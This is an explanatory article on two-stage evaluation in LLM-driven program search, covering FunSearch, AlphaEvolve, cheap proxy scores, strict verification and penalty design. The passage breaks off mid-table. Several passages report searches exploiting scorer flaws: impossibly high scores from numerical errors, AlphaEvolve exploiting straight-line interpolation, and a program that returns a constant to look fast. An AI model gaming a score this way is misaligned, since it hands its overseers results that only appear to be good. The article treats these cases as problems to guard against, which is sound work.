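# Cheap scores during search and strict verification of finalists in automated program and prompt search

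## What two-stage evaluation is and where it is used

In automated program search, a large language model writes and rewrites computer programs, other software scores them, and the better ones become the starting material for the next round. The same methods can search for prompts (the written instructions that steer a language model) or for mathematical objects such as dense packings of spheres. A single run tries anywhere from a hundred to a few million of these programs, prompts or objects, which are called candidates. Often the only fully trusted check is a long simulation, a formal proof or an expert's review, which is impractical to apply to every candidate.

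Two-stage evaluation uses a fast, approximate rating, called the cheap score, to guide a search and a strict check to decide which results people accept. The strict check is an exact, expensive or human verification, and it runs only on a few finalists with good cheap scores. A scorer can make two kinds of error. A false pass is accepting a bad candidate or rating it highly, and a false rejection is discarding a good or promising one. How much harm each error does depends on when in the search the strict check runs.

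### The search loop

Researchers had already paired language models with automatic scoring, for example to design virtual robots, but most later systems follow the form of the search loop in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a database of scored candidate programs, called the population. In each round, FunSearch draws two programs from the population, sorts them by score, and pastes them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, followed by a header for version 2 with no body. The language model writes the missing body. An evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output, and adds the others to the population with their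 scores.

High scorers become parents more often, and the rule is steep. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every input into clusters and draws cluster *i* with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favors the top. A lead of Δ in score multiplies the odds of becoming a parent by exp(Δ/T). With T at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 makes a cluster about seven times as likely to breed, whether the candidates earned that lead or the scorer made a mistake.

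FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from the model and typically scored programs on 150 processors in parallel. If each program took 20 minutes to score, the upper end of what the system could handle, a million evaluations would take about three months.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe FunSearch's successor in *AlphaEvolve*. The system runs the same loop with stronger models and edits whole code files, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function. It needs only thousands of samples, so each evaluation can use far more compute, and they consider on the order of 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve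 agent*, the service supplies the models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts. Customers must build the evaluator and make every decision about cheap and strict checks themselves.

Two-stage evaluation is useful when no single scorer is both fast and exact. Some problems have a scorer that is both, so they need no second stage. For example, FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. The evolved program ranks the vectors, and a fixed routine adds them one by one, skipping any that would break the rule. The score is the size of the finished set, so a score of 512 in eight dimensions proves that a cap set of that size exists.

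### Two designs that share the name "cascade"

Engineers use "cascade" for two arrangements that look alike on a diagram and fail differently. In a gate cascade, candidates face tests of rising cost before they can breed:

1. The model alters a parent and produces a new candidate.
2. The cheapest test runs, for instance whether the code compiles. Failures drop out.
3. A costlier test runs on the survivors, for instance a small sample of the benchmark. Those below a threshold drop out.
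4. The full evaluation runs on whatever is left.
5. Candidates that survive every test enter the population and can become parents.

With a deferred strict check, the cheap score alone steers the search:

1. The model alters a parent and produces a new candidate.
2. The cheap score rates it.
3. The candidate enters the population with that rating, and the system draws new parents from there.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the search budget runs out.
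5. The best-rated candidates become finalists, and the strict check decides which of them to accept.

False rejection is the main danger in the gate cascade. Later tests can still catch a bad candidate that passes an early one before it has offspring, but an early rejection removes a good candidate and any descendants it might have had. The risk grows with the number of steps needed to reach a good result. One improvement to a matrix-multiplication program in the AlphaEvolve white paper took 15 mutations. If gates wrongly rejected one in ten of the necessary intermediate programs, all 15 would survive only about 21 percent of the time (0.9 to the 15th power), unless the model proposed the lost steps again.

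The deferred design can be more lenient toward unfinished ideas, since a low score only makes a candidate less likely to be selected as a parent. Its weakness is false passes. The selection rule treats deserved and undeserved high scores the same way, so a flaw that the scorer doesn't detect can spread through the population before any strict check runs.

Two recent systems set strict conditions for candidates to advance. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that decide which parts of a long prompt a language model can drop from its working memory. Each candidate had to load without errors, pass a threshold on a small slice of RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, and then pass a test on a held-out slice. In the main run, the slices were 2 and 5 percent. Only candidates that passed every test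 entered the population, with a fitness score that gave the larger slice three quarters of the weight. In *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), the candidates were components of an optimization method that repeatedly tears down and rebuilds part of a solution. A candidate received the full assessment only if its results on small problem instances ranked in the top 20 percent of all candidates evaluated so far in the run.

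A fixed score threshold can leave a weak round with no candidates to advance. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) searches for reinforcement-learning algorithms, and its most thorough evaluation takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. While quota remains, it promotes the round's best candidate to the middle evaluation level even if that candidate misses the threshold.

The last gate need not be especially strict. Poudel and colleagues ran the full benchmark only after the search, so their system combines a cascade of gates inside the search loop with a strict check after it. I expect most serious systems to end up with a similar combination.

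### Both designs in AlphaEvolve

The AlphaEvolve white paper describes a gated form of evaluation, which it calls an "evaluation cascade". The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a new program moves to the next set only after "sufficiently promising results in all earlier stages". New programs also run at small scale first to filter out broken ones. The matrix-multiplication search used this cascade with an exact score. The evaluator rounded every number in a proposed scheme to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that numerical error could not make an incorrect scheme look valid.

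The white paper doesn't separately name the deferred strict check, but several of its engineering results depended on one. When AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a core routine in most language models, the search compared each modification with the original code on random inputs. Because this could miss errors on untested inputs, human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The routine ran 32 percent faster. For Google's data-center scheduler, the search scored candidate rules using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

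FunSearch had taken a similar approach to bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible. It evolved a packing rule on generated instances, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the rule on the standard benchmark sets only after the evolution ended. On the set with the largest instances, the rule used 2.47 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94 percent for the common "best fit" rule.

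In mathematics, the search score and the final check can differ even more. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points over a finite number system that contain a line in every direction. The score was a construction's average normalized size over many such systems, which cannot prove a general formula because it covers only finitely many cases. When a construction did well, the mathematicians asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula and a proof, and compared the formula with the sizes they had already recorded. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

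### Google's advice to developers

In Google Cloud's documentation for the service, *Evaluator implementation patterns* and *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describe an evaluator's three tiers as follows.

| Tier | What it tests | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Syntax, compilation, security and policy rules | Stops the evaluation and brings a huge flat penalty |
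| Verification | Unit tests, functional tests, constraints | Lowers the score in proportion to the tests failed |
| Evaluation | Speed, memory, cost, accuracy or a simulated outcome | Yields a poor performance score |

Validation is a pass/fail gate, while verification is closer to a graded score. A program that passes four tests out of five should get 0.8, because a program with no score drops out of the search. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* instead recommends making correctness a hard gate and giving any wrong candidate a failing score, however fast it runs. The two recommendations are compatible only if the penalty for failed tests outweighs anything a wrong program could gain on other parts of the score.

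On the same page, Google Cloud recommends keeping each evaluation to roughly ten minutes or less so that the loop keeps moving. This limit applies to waiting time, so an evaluation can still use the white paper's 100 compute-hours if the work runs in parallel, though meeting the limit would take 600 machines. For resource-intensive objectives, Google Cloud suggests a cascade, with a check on every candidate and the full evaluation only for promising ones. It also notes that many deployments use a lightweight method to guide the search and a resource-intensive one to confirm the winners, which is the deferred design. Human judgment can be used only in that confirmation step, because AlphaEvolve requires an automatic score for every candidate.

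Google offers this as practical guidance, without measurements. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from evolving agent scaffolds, the programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. On two question-answering benchmarks, candidates improved nearly as much when scored on a random subset of the tasks as when scored on all of them, but improved little without feedback. However, the partial and full scores measured the same thing with different amounts of noise. The result applies only weakly to a search that tests candidates on random inputs and then requires a proof of correctness, because those are different kinds of check.

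### Older relatives

Screening candidates with a quick test before running slower ones is much older than language models. Cascaded image classifiers, used in face detection, run a very fast test on every patch of a picture and slower tests only on the few patches that might contain a face. Drug developers put large libraries of compounds through a quick laboratory assay, retest the hits more carefully, and take a handful on to animal and human trials. Successive halving, Hyperband and racing, which Luo and colleagues name as forerunners, are closer to program search. They shift evaluation effort toward the configurations that are doing well and drop the weak ones early. In image and drug screening, the items exist before the screening starts, so an error affects one item, whereas in a search loop it also affects which candidates are generated later.

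### A running example

To illustrate the savings with invented round numbers, suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, the cheap score takes 2 seconds per candidate, and the strict check takes 10 minutes. A run of 10,000 candidates is large by the standard of Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices*, which recommends starting at about 100 programs and going up to thousands for hard problems, but small compared with FunSearch's million.

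Checking every candidate strictly takes 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 machine-hours. Computing the cheap score for all of them takes 5.6 hours, and strict checks on 50 finalists add 8.3, for a total of about 13.9 hours, or about 1/120 of the time. A gate cascade that passed the top fifth to the strict check would take roughly 339 hours.

With 150 machines running in parallel, the 1,667 hours of checking would take about 11 hours, so a team with that much hardware might reasonably skip the cheap score. If a human expert has to spend ten minutes on each candidate, checking all 10,000 takes 42 working weeks, while checking the 50 finalists takes about a day. The time saved is only useful if those 50 include good candidates. If just 1 percent of the 10,000 get high scores they shouldn't, there would be 100 false passes among the contenders for the 50 places.

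## Choosing and testing the cheap score

Whether the 50 finalists in the running example include the best of the 10,000 candidates depends on where the cheap score and the strict check disagree. A developer can get a cheap score by testing on fewer or smaller inputs, measuring more coarsely, measuring an easier quantity, predicting the strict result with a fitted model, or running the exact check in faster code that nobody has proved correct. Each method introduces a different kind of error. Running a few dozen strict checks before the search starts will usually show how serious the errors are.

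### Five ways to make a score cheap

Using fewer or smaller test inputs saves the most time when the time per check grows steeply with input size. If a check takes time proportional to the cube of the input size, halving the size cuts the time to an eighth. The typical error is a candidate that does well on the tested inputs and poorly on others. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, including the 2,112 tiles needed for the original problem's 2025 × 2025 grid. When they ran one such program on every n, its tilings were optimal for some of the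 other sizes but not for the rest. A random subset of the real test inputs carries less of this risk, because it doesn't systematically leave out one kind of input.

A coarser measurement samples a continuous object at finitely many points, so it typically errs by missing what happens between them. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the numerical estimates were wrong. The mathematicians write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals reduce to finite sums.

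A developer can also build a coarse score whose errors never make a candidate look better than it is. Another task was to trace the curve of the smallest share of triangles a graph can have for each share of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines, and gave a better score for a smaller area under the lines. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can dip below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The mathematicians then used two facts about the curve, that it never falls and never climbs with a slope above 3, to draw lines that cannot pass below it. With that pessimistic score, the search converged to the correct answer.

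Measuring an easier quantity changes the target itself. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a question about spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Each pattern has a degree, a whole number that sets how finely it oscillates. Rudin asked whether patterns of higher and higher degree can stay flat, meaning that the highest peak stays within a fixed multiple of the root-mean-square size. The peak is somewhat expensive to compute, so the search used the fourth-power norm,

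‖u‖₄ = (average of |u|⁴ over the sphere)^(1/4).

The fourth power gives extra weight to high peaks. For spherical harmonics, the average has an exact formula in terms of the pattern's coefficients, which comes from rewriting each product of two harmonics as a sum of single harmonics until only simple integrals remain.

On a sphere with total area 1, the fourth-power norm never exceeds the maximum, so a pattern with a large norm cannot be flat, but one with a small norm may not be flat either. For example, take a function whose size is 1 almost everywhere and 10 on one hundred-thousandth of the sphere. Its average fourth power is about 1 + 10,000/100,000 = 1.1, which gives a norm of about 1.02, although the maximum is 10. Harmonics of low degree are too smooth to have such a thin spike, but higher degrees allow thinner ones. The norm therefore becomes a less reliable substitute for the maximum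 at the higher degrees, where Rudin's question is more interesting. The preliminary runs went up to degree 30 and minimized only the fourth-power norm. A strict check would compute the maximum for the finalists.

A fitted surrogate is a model that learns from past strict results to predict the result for a new candidate. Google Cloud advises developers to tune such a model on observed outcomes and validate it on data that played no part in the tuning. For goals that only an expert can judge, it suggests conjoint analysis: the expert picks the better of two outputs, many times over, and a logistic regression fitted to those choices becomes the score. In the usual form of this model, a candidate with measurable features φ gets the score w·φ, and the expert prefers candidate a to candidate b with probability

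1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ_a − φ_b))).

The regression finds the weights w that make the expert's actual choices most likely. Google Cloud recommends this kind of fixed function over live ratings from a language model, which it considers slow, noisy and easy to game. Surrogates tend to be wrong about candidates unlike their training examples, and a successful search produces such candidates, so some systems refit the surrogate as results from strict verification come in.

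A faster implementation of the exact check measures the same quantity but may compute it incorrectly. In a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, Georgiev and colleagues scored a candidate by where the function last changes sign. They wrote a fast but "leaky" verifier in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one in exact fractions. Near zero, a rounding error can flip the computed sign, so the fast verifier can miss a sign change. Sometimes a proof can show that a floating-point result is sufficient. In the problem of placing as many unit spheres as possible around a central one, the evaluator added up all the overlaps in floating point. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results guaranteed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

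### An evolved verifier for MAX-k-CUT

The best-documented case of fast but unproven code is in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025). The paper studies MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. Nagda and colleagues wanted to prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a certain factor of the best cut.

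Such proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Here the starting problem was to tell nearly solvable systems of equations of the form x + y + z = b modulo k from very unsolvable ones. The translation replaces each equation with a small graph called a gadget. More of the gadget's edges can be cut, meaning that they run between groups, if the equation holds than if it fails. Suppose a share c of the edges can be cut in graphs made from nearly solvable systems, and at most a share s in graphs made from very unsolvable ones. Then approximating MAX-k-CUT better than s/c is also hard, so a lower ratio makes a stronger theorem. The final translation for k = 3 had c = 57/62 and s = 55/62, which gives a ratio of 55/57, or about 0.965.

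Computing c and s for a proposed gadget requires finding its best cuts, which is itself a MAX-k-CUT problem. Each of the gadget's m vertices can go into any of k groups, so a brute-force verifier has to check on the order of k^m arrangements. It can't safely skip any, because missing a larger cut would make s too low and the theorem false. The final gadgets had 14 vertices for k = 3 and 19 for k = 4, or about 4.8 million and 275 billion arrangements.

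For the harder k = 3 gadgets, adding vertices consistently gave better results, but larger gadgets took longer to score, and this was the only obstacle to using them. With brute-force scoring, AlphaEvolve slowed down significantly at 11 vertices. Nagda and colleagues also thought existing general-purpose solvers were unlikely to score the gadgets fast enough. In one test, a solver took 10 hours on a heavily simplified version of the gadget problem.

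The researchers used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the verifier. They built a dataset of MAX-k-CUT problems from 20 random models, with varying amounts of planted structure, and asked for code that handled the largest possible m in an average of one second or less. For k = 3, the winning program moved most of the computation into a highly optimized numerical routine. For k = 4, it used branch and bound, which skips groups of arrangements once it can show that none will beat the best cut found so far. Both programs were about 10,000 times faster than brute force on problems the size of the final gadgets.

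A verifier could become faster by giving wrong answers, so Nagda and colleagues used two automatic checks. Each new verifier had to give the right answers on the dataset, and a separate language model had to judge its code correct. Incorrect verifiers passed when either check was used alone. The researchers also read the code of the improved verifiers themselves, because a program could have been right only on the synthetic problems. They concluded that the two checks together were enough.

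Brute force was too slow to compute the dataset's correct answers for large m, so the researchers took them from earlier evolved verifiers that had passed the checks. If one of those verifiers made a mistake, later verifiers could have been tested against a wrong answer.

The theorems don't depend on any of this, because Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets by brute force, covering every arrangement. The fast verifier took about one second for a 19-vertex gadget, so with a 10,000-fold speedup, the same check by brute force would take nearly three hours. That's reasonable for a finished result, but checking even 1,000 gadgets this way during the search would have taken almost four months on one machine.

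The brute-force check only protects against false passes. If the fast verifier had underrated a good gadget, the search would have dropped it and nobody would have known. The published ratios are therefore correct, but not necessarily the best the search could have found. For MAX-4-CUT, the new result lowered the record ratio from 0.9883 to 0.987. For MAX-3-CUT, the new ratio of 0.965 beat the best earlier gadget proof but not the overall record of about 0.941, which was proved with a different technique.

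Speeding up the exact check by hand is worth trying before approximating it. For a gadget related to the traveling salesman problem, the same researchers had to check about 11! (roughly 40 million) constraints, and a carefully written verifier did so in about a second.

### Restricting candidates until the exact check is cheap

Another option is to keep the exact check and allow only candidates that are easy to check. Georgiev and colleagues did this when they looked for arrangements of points and lines in which as many points as possible lie on as many lines as possible. Floating-point arithmetic can't reliably tell a point on a line from a point very slightly off it. They therefore allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. A point (x, y) lies on the line y = (a/b)x + c/d exactly when

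b·d·y = a·d·x + b·c,

and a computer can test this equation in whole numbers without any rounding. AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid with lines chosen to pass through as many of its points as possible.

This score has no false passes, but the restriction to integer coordinates excludes some arrangements from the search. For example, some known point-line configurations cannot be drawn with integer coordinates. The restriction is therefore useful for finding a valid example but poorly suited to determining the best possible value.

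Nagda and colleagues avoided that loss in another part of their work, where they searched for Ramanujan graphs with very large cuts. Ramanujan graphs are a class of highly regular graphs, and checking whether a graph belongs to the class is quick. Finding a graph's largest cut takes exponential time, but counting the edges in a given cut is easy. Each candidate therefore paired a graph with one specific cut as evidence, and its score was the share of edges that crossed the cut. A graph outside the Ramanujan class scored minus infinity.

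Such a score can be too low if the graph comes with a poor cut, but it can never be too high. The search can use any graph, though it now has to find a good cut too. Earlier work on these problems had used graphs of up to 12 vertices, whereas AlphaEvolve found useful ones with as many as 163. For graphs with four edges at each vertex, the best known cut rose from 7/8 of the edges (0.875) to 113/124 (0.911).

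### Testing the score before the search

Google Cloud asks for a score that rises whenever a solution improves. Few approximate scores fully meet that standard, so it makes sense to measure how close a proposed score comes. The developer runs both the cheap score and the strict check on a sample of candidates, then compares the results using three measures.

Rank correlation shows how well the two orderings agree overall. Spearman's version, for n candidates without ties, is

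ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means exactly reversed orderings. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead: it is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. With no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

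Recall of the true top k is the share of the k best candidates by the strict check that are also among the k best by the cheap score. The loss from choosing the candidate with the highest cheap score is the gap between its strict result and the best strict result in the sample, usually given as a percentage of the best.

The following table uses invented scores for ten candidates.

| Candidate | Strict score | Cheap score | Strict rank | Cheap rank |
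|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.88 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 91 | 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 78 | 0.93 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 75 | 0.90 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 66 | 0.71 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 58 | 0.60 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 49 | 0.52 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 37 | 0.41 | 8 | 8 |
| I | 24 | 0.25 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 10 | 0.12 | 10 | 10 |

Four candidates have ranks that differ by 2, so Σd² is 16 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. Kendall's tau is 0.82, because the two scores order only 4 of the 45 pairs differently. Both correlations are high, but the cheap score's top two are C and D, while the true top two are A and B, so recall of the top two is zero. Choosing C, the cheap score's top candidate, gives a strict score of 78 instead of 95, a loss of 18 percent.

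The overall correlation is high because the cheap score easily separates the mediocre candidates from the bad ones. Among the best four alone, however, Spearman's ρ is −0.6. A search that starts with poor programs could still make good progress with this score, since at first it only has to separate candidates like F and H. Once most of the population is as good as A to D, selection favors the wrong candidates. Sending four finalists to the strict check would recover A, but sending only two would not.

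Which measure matters most depends on what the search is for. Rank correlation is a fair guide to how well a score will steer the early rounds. Recall is more informative for choosing finalists, and the developer should calculate it with the number of finalists the budget allows. If the developer will deploy a single winner without checking any others, the loss matters most.

The sample matters as much as the measure. It needs some candidates with low cheap scores, because a sample of only high scorers can't reveal false rejections. It also needs some candidates that are actually good, which before a search may have to come from the published literature or a short trial run. In the running example, 100 strict checks would take almost 17 machine-hours, more than the 13.9 for the whole two-stage search. Thirty checks would take five machine-hours and would probably be enough to expose a badly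 misleading score, though they would give only a rough estimate of top-k recall. With 150 machines, either test would take ten minutes.

### Evidence from neural architecture search

The largest body of measurements on cheap scores comes from neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. The strict check is to train a network fully and measure its accuracy, which takes hours. A zero-cost proxy scores the untrained network in seconds, usually from a single pass of data through it. Researchers have published benchmarks that record the trained accuracy of every network in a collection, so anyone can compare a proxy's ranking with the ranking by trained accuracy.

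In one such collection of 15,625 networks, the Spearman correlations between 13 proxies and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, ranged from −0.27 to 0.78 (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026, *ZAPS*). Very simple measures did nearly as well as the best ones. A group of four that includes the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations had correlations between 0.68 and 0.73. Anyone proposing an elaborate proxy should first check that it beats a crude measure such as the candidate's size. Combining proxies also helps less than one might hope. For example, the parameter and operation counts have a correlation of 0.996 with each other, so using both adds almost no information.

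A proxy that works in one setting can be misleading in another. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) compared about twenty proxies on two families of networks from the same benchmark suite. Networks in the first family differ in how their parts connect, and those in the second differ in size. Some of the Kendall's tau values on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Proxy | What it measures | Connection family | Size family |
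|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo | Redundancy among a layer's features | 0.730 | −0.601 |
| NASWOT | How differently the network responds to different inputs | 0.604 | 0.430 |
| ZiCo | Consistency of gradients across batches of data | 0.604 | 0.709 |
| Parameter count | Size | 0.576 | 0.190 |
| Bi-EZP | Fitted combination of four proxies | 0.809 | 0.792 |

MeCo orders about 86 percent of pairs correctly in the connection family but only about 20 percent in the size family, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The two tests use the same dataset and differ only in the kind of candidate. A correlation measured in one search space is therefore weak evidence that a score will work in another.

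The proxy in the last row was itself found by program search. Lai and colleagues had a language model write programs that combine four existing proxies, and a numerical optimizer tuned each program's coefficients. From a sample of 1,000 networks with known accuracies, they used 80 percent for tuning and the rest to choose between programs. They kept the networks outside this sample for the final evaluation. The resulting proxy beat the strongest earlier combination, which scored 0.782 and 0.771 on the two families, but the gain is modest and came from runs with a single fixed random seed. A version fitted on CIFAR-10 also did less well on a different task, scoring 0.731 on a small-image version of the ImageNet dataset, compared with 0.775 for one fitted on that dataset directly.

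Touayouch and colleagues measured recall as well. Their system, ZAPS, trains a surrogate on proxy ranks and a description of each network's structure, and uses it to decide which networks deserve a full evaluation. With 200 full evaluations, ZAPS reached an average of 52.3 percent of the true top 100 networks on CIFAR-10. Picking 200 networks at random would reach about 1.3 percent, so the cheap information is very valuable, even though it still misses nearly half of the best networks. (This is a more generous measure than comparing two top-100 lists, because it counts a top network found anywhere among the 200 evaluations.)

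The choice of training examples strongly affected the surrogate. ZAPS uses the first quarter of its budget on a starting sample, half from networks that the proxies score highly and half spread across the whole collection. Touayouch and colleagues argue that a sample of only high-scoring networks would leave the surrogate unable to correct the proxies' mistakes. When they removed the structured starting sample, recall fell by 16 to 23 percentage points.

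These measurements probably overstate how well cheap scores will work in a program search, where new candidates can descend from ones the score overrated. That doesn't happen with the networks in a benchmark. A developer can allow for this by repeating the test on the best candidates from a trial run. If the correlation among them is much lower than in the original sample, the score needs improvement before the full search begins.

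## How strict the score should be during search

A score that takes little compute can agree well with the strict check on finished candidates and still be useless for guiding a search. If nearly all candidates fail and every failure gets the same score, the search can't rank the failures. FunSearch's selection rule gives programs with equal scores equal odds of becoming a parent, so a program one line from working has no advantage over one that prints nonsense. A more lenient score restores the ranking but also lets flawed candidates become parents. The right strictness depends mostly on how rare valid candidates are and how much breaking the rules can raise a candidate's score.

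### What all-or-nothing scoring costs

Suppose a program needs four fixes in a fixed order, and each mutation has a 0.1 chance of supplying the next one. If the score rises with every fix, the search can build on each improved program. It needs an average of 10 candidates per fix, or about 40 in total.

Suppose the score is all-or-nothing and the search has no memory, so it discards every program that still fails and returns to the original. A single candidate must then contain all four fixes, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, so the search needs about 10,000 candidates on average. With the 2-second score from the running example, that takes 5.6 hours instead of 80 seconds. A run of exactly 10,000 candidates would have a 37 percent chance of finding no working program. In general, finding n fixes that each have probability p takes about n/p candidates with partial credit and 1/pⁿ without it.

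The example assumes that the attempts are independent, that the chance stays at 0.1, that the score registers every fix, and that no mutation undoes an earlier one. Some changes to these assumptions matter little. If one mutation can supply several fixes, the graded search needs 37 candidates instead of 40. If the fixes can come in any order, the graded search needs about 20, and the all-or-nothing search still needs 10,000.

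Dropping the no-memory assumption matters more. If failing programs stay in the population and the search picks parents among them at random, some lineages collect fixes by luck. Finding the first fully repaired program then takes on the order of 1,000 candidates, far fewer than 10,000 but still about 25 times as many as the graded search needs.

A language model can also use information from a failed program that scores zero. In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), a system that evolves fast code for graphics processors, the evaluator returns compiler results, correctness results and error logs along with the speed measurements. If the model is given the error message, its chance of making the next fix may be much higher than 0.1. Not every system uses this information in its search, however. Google Cloud advises developers to record the type of failure for debugging but notes that AlphaEvolve doesn't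 use it as a search signal.

Graded scores can mislead, too. A correct fix may break a test that the program had been passing by accident, lowering the score even though the program has improved. If two changes improve the program only when both are in place, credit for individual tests won't help the search find the first one.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much feedback helps in a real search. It compared searches that refine earlier candidates with searches that spend all their model calls on independent variations of the starting program. On a scale where 1.0 matches the best published result, refinement raised the score by up to 0.119 with 128 calls on a circle-packing task, but by only 0.016 on a task where scores were already near the ceiling. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of refinement because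 they use the best of several ways to split the calls. They also come from tasks with valid candidates that could be ranked, so they don't measure how much feedback helps when almost every candidate fails.

### Touching cylinders and convex polygons

Georgiev and colleagues faced a choice between strict and graded scores when they tried to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. An obvious strict score would count the touching cylinders and give minus infinity to any illegal arrangement. Two such cylinders touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart, which almost never happens in an arbitrary arrangement, and this score would treat a gap of a millionth the same as a gap of 50.

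They instead asked AlphaEvolve to minimize

L = Σ (2 − d_ij)²,

where d_ij is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Bringing any pair closer to the right distance lowers the loss. The mathematicians write that the continuous score led to a faster and more successful search, though they give no figures for a run with the count.

For seven cylinders, the loss fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, so no pair missed the correct distance by more than a few trillionths. Known techniques can turn an arrangement this accurate into a rigorous proof. The first proof that seven cylinders can all touch took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another.

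For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the loss below 0.003, which corresponds to an average miss of roughly 0.01 per pair. This suggested that no solution existed. Eight cylinders must satisfy 28 distance conditions with only 26 adjustable numbers, whereas seven have 21 conditions and 22 numbers. A failed search can't prove impossibility, but *Mutually touching cylinders* (Kitamura, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since given a computer-assisted proof that seven is the maximum.

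Georgiev and colleagues used a hard gate for a problem from Erdős and Szekeres, which asks how many points in the plane, with no three on a line, guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. AlphaEvolve tried to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points without creating any convex k-gon, and the loss was the number of convex k-gons. The evaluator returned minus infinity if two points were too close together or if three points formed a triangle whose area was too small.

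The gate makes sense here because rounding errors in a near-degenerate arrangement can change which polygons the evaluator counts as convex. With only a mild penalty, the search could have accepted slight degeneracy to get a lower but incorrect count. The gate still left the search many different scores to rank, since with k = 8 there are 65 points and about 5 billion ways to choose eight of them, and the whole-number count can fall in many small steps. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with a single convex k-gon, but never one without any, which earlier proofs had already ruled out for k up to 6.

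In another polygon problem, the mathematicians wanted a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. They scaled the polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so halving that side quadrupled the result. This removed the incentive to bunch points together without declaring any arrangement invalid.

In most of these searches, the candidate was a program that looked for a good construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score was that of the best construction it found. Hard gates do less harm in this setup because they apply only to the program's final answer, so the program can use its own smooth loss while it searches. In a problem about packing squares into a larger square, any overlap scored minus infinity, yet AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings for seven numbers of squares.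 It missed them for some larger numbers, and the mathematicians didn't test whether a graded overlap penalty would have helped.

### Hard gates and soft penalties

Google Cloud recommends both partial credit for passing some tests and a hard gate on correctness. In its guide to evaluator patterns, it suggests soft penalties "even for hard system constraints", based on how close a candidate comes to satisfying them. In its guide to choosing a target, it calls the hard gate the primary defense against gaming, but adds that a developer can turn one objective into a constraint and penalize violations.

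The usual soft penalty, as Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* writes it, is

Obj = Score − w × Penalty.

If the weight w is too low, the search can get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. Suppose the score is how many times faster a program runs than the original, and the penalty is the share of five tests that the program fails. One program is correct and 1.3 times as fast. A second skips a difficult case, so it is twice as fast but fails one test. A third returns a constant, so it is 50 times as fast but fails four tests.

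| Program | Speed | Tests failed | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 100 | Speed counts only if all tests pass |
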